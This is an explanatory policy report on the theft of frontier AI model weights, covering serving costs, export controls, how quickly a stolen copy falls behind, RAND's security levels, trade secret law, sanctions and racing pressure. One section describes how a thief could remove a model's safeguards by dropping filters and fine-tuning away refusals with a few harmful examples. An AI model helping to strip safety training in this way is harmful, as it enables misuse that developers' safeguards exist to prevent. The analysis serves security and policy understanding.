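Jain and colleagues also say that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and so wipe out the original developer's advantage. The thief would avoid the entire cost of training, but would still need chips and electricity for every answer.

DeepSeek's published figures suggest how many AI agents a thief could run. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough memory to hold DeepSeek's V3 model. On one day in February 2025, DeepSeek served V3 and R1 to all their users with an average of about 227 servers, or 1,800 chips. Those servers generated 168 billion tokens, about 740 million each. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second around the clock produces 2.6 million a day, so one server could run nearly 300 agents. American frontier models are probably larger. If one needed five times as much computing power per token, the same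 server could still run more than 50 agents.

A thief who wanted the stolen model for a few hundred hackers or engineers would need only a handful of servers, so export controls would hardly get in the way. Selling it to the public would take many more chips. DeepSeek needed nearly as many chips to serve the public as it had used for V3's final training run, which took 2,048 chips and about two months.

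The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules first restricted chips based on how much arithmetic they could do and how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed weaker chips for China. One of them, the H20, could do about a seventh of the arithmetic of the leading H100 but moved data to and from its own memory slightly faster. That made it poor for training models but rather good for running them, which is what someone with stolen weights would want to do. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got a quarter of the revenue.

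CyberScoop reported that one round of additions to the Entity List was meant to stop the Chinese government from getting high-performance computers to build AI for military use. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres covers companies that rent the chips instead of buying them. Enforcement is uneven. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation and that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was charged over exports to China.

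Stealing a model's weights would get around part of the effect of export controls on chips. The controls do most to slow a country's training of new models, which needs many chips working together for months, and a thief can skip that stage. The controls would still limit how many people could use the stolen copy and would limit the training of a successor.

### How fast the copy ages

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If a thief never improves the copy, then after *t* months the best models handle tasks longer by a factor of

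2^(t / 3.6)

After a year, the best models can do tasks about 10 times (2^3.33) as long as the stolen model can. The best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer test, so at that pace a copy of the best model from a year earlier would manage tasks of about 2.7 hours. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets its cutoff for frontier AI at one year, so the copy would be about to lose that status.

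How much the thief gains depends on how good its own models already are. Suppose it is nine months behind, the upper end of Ahmed's estimate for Chinese companies, and improves its models at the leader's pace.

| Months since the theft | Leader's newest model compared with the copy | Copy compared with the thief's own newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same | 5.7 times longer tasks |
| 3 | 1.8 times longer tasks | 3.2 times longer tasks |
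| 6 | 3.2 times longer tasks | 1.8 times longer tasks |
| 9 | 5.7 times longer tasks | Same |
| 12 | 10 times longer tasks | About half as long |

Stolen weights are useful for roughly as long as the thief's own models were behind the stolen one. For a criminal group with no models of its own, they are useful for roughly as long as the best open-weight model was behind.

The factor of ten exaggerates how much value the copy loses in most uses. Someone who needs a two-hour job done does not need a model that can do 27 hours of work. A competent thief would also keep training the copy. A model that can help make a dangerous pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so other skills may improve at a different rate.

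But a year-old copy would be worth much less than a tenth of the newest model in two situations. If the thief tried to sell it, customers would have better models available, and perhaps free ones that were just as good. If the thief used it for hacking, defenders with newer models could already have fixed the flaws it would find.

Using the copy for AI research could change these results. If it made the thief's researchers one and a half times as fast, their own models would match the copy after six months instead of nine, leaving them six months behind the leader. They would keep that three-month gain even after the copy became obsolete. The gain would be larger if AI contributed more to research, though the leader's researchers would also speed up, using better models. The thief would have to divide its chips between running the copy and doing experiments, so export controls would reduce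 the gain.

Stealing weights could also leave the thief worse off. East German firms that received more stolen information did less research of their own, and a company that relied on repeated thefts could lose the ability to build a model on its own.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, defines five levels of security, each based on the strongest attacker a company could probably keep out. RAND is an American research institute with long ties to the government's national security work.

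| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

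Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would take help from national security agencies. Under their budgets, an attack on the scale of level 4 costs far less than developing a frontier model, so a government that could run one would save money by stealing the weights.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had strengthened its security to protect Claude Opus 4's weights against most attackers, but it explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This is roughly a claim to level 3 of RAND's security levels, which Google DeepMind has also used to set its security recommendations.

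Recent security reviews were less favorable. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below level 3. The difference determines whether Anthropic met its own standard. Under either rating, neither company could reliably stop a skilled government team.

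Outsiders can't easily check on companies. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies should not be "checking their own homework" and propose independent auditors with access to confidential information. They judge that current best practice reaches only the lowest of their four grades of assurance.

Governments have asked for less than the upper security levels. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but it doesn't set a minimum level. The European Union's 2025 code of practice asks signatories to protect their models against insiders and non-state outside attackers, and to decide for themselves which other attackers to expect. The White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web.

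ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the same reviews, says that stronger security could cost the companies heavily. One reason is that researchers who need permission to access a model run fewer experiments on it, which slows their work.

### Trade secret law

Weights a company keeps private probably count as a trade secret in the United States. According to Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, the test for a trade secret is almost the same under federal law and the law of nearly every state, and it closely matches the three conditions WIPO lists.

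The only condition in much doubt is that the owner take reasonable steps to keep the secret. A thief's lawyers could argue that a company at level 3 has not done so, since it knows that state hackers want its weights. They would probably lose. In 1970 a federal appeals court heard a case about photographers who had flown over an unfinished Du Pont chemical plant to photograph a secret process. The court held that Du Pont did not have to put a roof over the plant during construction to keep its rights.

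Trade secret protection also ends when the secret becomes generally known. Sprankling cites a California decision that posting a secret online does not necessarily end protection if the posting is obscure or short-lived. Weights that thousands of people had downloaded, as happened with LLaMA, would be unlikely to keep that protection. The owner could still sue the thief, but probably not a stranger who later used the file.

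The owner can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 for damages, an order to stop using the secret or, in extreme cases, seizure of the copy. An American judge can send marshals to seize a copy in California but not one in a Shanghai data centre, and China does not extradite its own citizens to the United States.

American courts can sometimes reach a foreign company that does business in the United States. In 2020, a Chicago jury found that Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, had used secrets taken by engineers it hired from Motorola's Malaysian office. In 2024, an appeals court let Motorola recover profits from Hytera's sales around the world because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. American courts would not have that basis for reaching a company that ran stolen weights only for Chinese customers.

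Blocking imports would not help much either. The US International Trade Commission can keep out goods made with stolen secrets, and in 2011 an appeals court upheld its exclusion of Chinese railway wheels made that way. But the same court ruled in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical goods and not data sent over the internet, which is how a stolen model would reach American users.

The victim would also have to prove the theft. In the Douyin case, the Beijing court could compare the two companies' weights directly. An accused foreign company that served its model only over the internet would not volunteer its weights, and similar answers from the two models would not prove that the weights were stolen, because distillation could also produce them.

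Stolen weights lose their value faster than courts act. Ding was sentenced more than four years after he began taking documents. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company charged over secrets behind a Du Pont white pigment, and it cannot bring those charges again. Walter Liew, the California businessman who supplied the secrets, had been sentenced to fifteen years in 2014. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* calls criminal prosecution "often the hardest and most resource intensive place to obtain a result".

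American officials have begun to use sanctions instead. In February 2026 they imposed the first penalties under a 2022 law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. On 19 October the State Department used the law against Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three organisations linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus is a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. The penalties on one of the MiraclePlus funds freeze its American property, ban nearly all transactions with it and limit its access to American loans, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026).

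ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised "necessary measures". Sanctions could make it hard for a thief to sell a stolen model to Western companies or pay for foreign chips. They would not bring the copy back, and they would barely affect a military laboratory with no foreign business.

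### Would theft discourage investment?

A developer that expects its weights to be stolen has less reason to spend billions on training. Kao and Tadepalli found that American firms that lost secrets to spies cut their research spending heavily. A stolen frontier model would keep its capabilities, so the victim would not get the decade that German chemical firms had while Americans learned to use their patents.

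A leading company whose weights are stolen still has everything it needs to make the next model. Most of the revenue it lost would have to come from customers who chose a copy sold by a company under sanctions, even as that copy fell further behind the original every month. Many companies would refuse to buy it on legal grounds alone. German chemical firms also kept inventing after they lost their American patents. The losses that Kao and Tadepalli measured may overstate what a fast-moving AI company would suffer, since revenue fell most in industries that do little research. But the case for limited losses is much weaker if thefts are repeated, because each new model would then face a rival selling the same thing almost at once.

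Expected theft would probably do less harm to a leading company than to a smaller one whose only valuable asset is a single model.

### Safeguards that a thief can remove

AI companies limit misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what customers ask and receive, and watching for abuse and closing accounts. A thief with the weights could run the model without the filters, and the company could not cut off access. The thief could also weaken the refusals with further training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training on as few as ten harmful examples removed much of the caution of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

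Open-weight models are already easier to manipulate, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes, so a thief gains only what the stolen model can do beyond the best model that anyone can download. By late 2026 that difference had become small for writing code but, judging by Kimi K3's weak results in the July government tests, was still large for hacking.

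Who steals the weights also matters. A foreign intelligence agency already has hackers and weapons scientists, and it has good reason to keep a stolen model secret. A criminal group might sell the model or post it online, after which nobody could control it. Level 3 is meant to stop criminals, so if the reviews are right, the companies are closest to preventing the thefts that would spread a model most widely. But a stolen model that later leaked from a government would be just as hard to contain.

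### Racing

A company or country with a lead over its competitors has time to be cautious, and can delay a release to finish safety tests without falling behind. Theft of its model weights would take that time away, and fear of theft alone might make it hurry.

The early nuclear arms race is some evidence for this. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The bomb closely followed an American design supplied by spies, and historians often estimate that the spying saved the programme a year or two. Five months after the test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. He was responding to the test as well as the spying, and the Soviet Union would soon have had a bomb anyway, so the theft brought his decision forward.

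One objection is that theft closes the gap only briefly. In the table above, the leader is ahead of the thief's copy again within months, and the renewed lead could still leave some time for testing. This holds only if the thief cannot steal the next model too and the copy does not speed up the thief's research much. Another objection is that Chinese open-weight models have been closing the gap without any known theft, as CBS News reports, so the leaders may already be hurrying for other reasons.

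Preventing theft can also add to the pressure. A company that moved to level 4 or 5 alone would slow its own research while its rivals carried on, so every company has a reason to wait for the others. According to Mehta, experts quoted after the December reviews asked for more government oversight and investment. Public money or a common requirement would give companies less reason to wait, at least among those in the same country.
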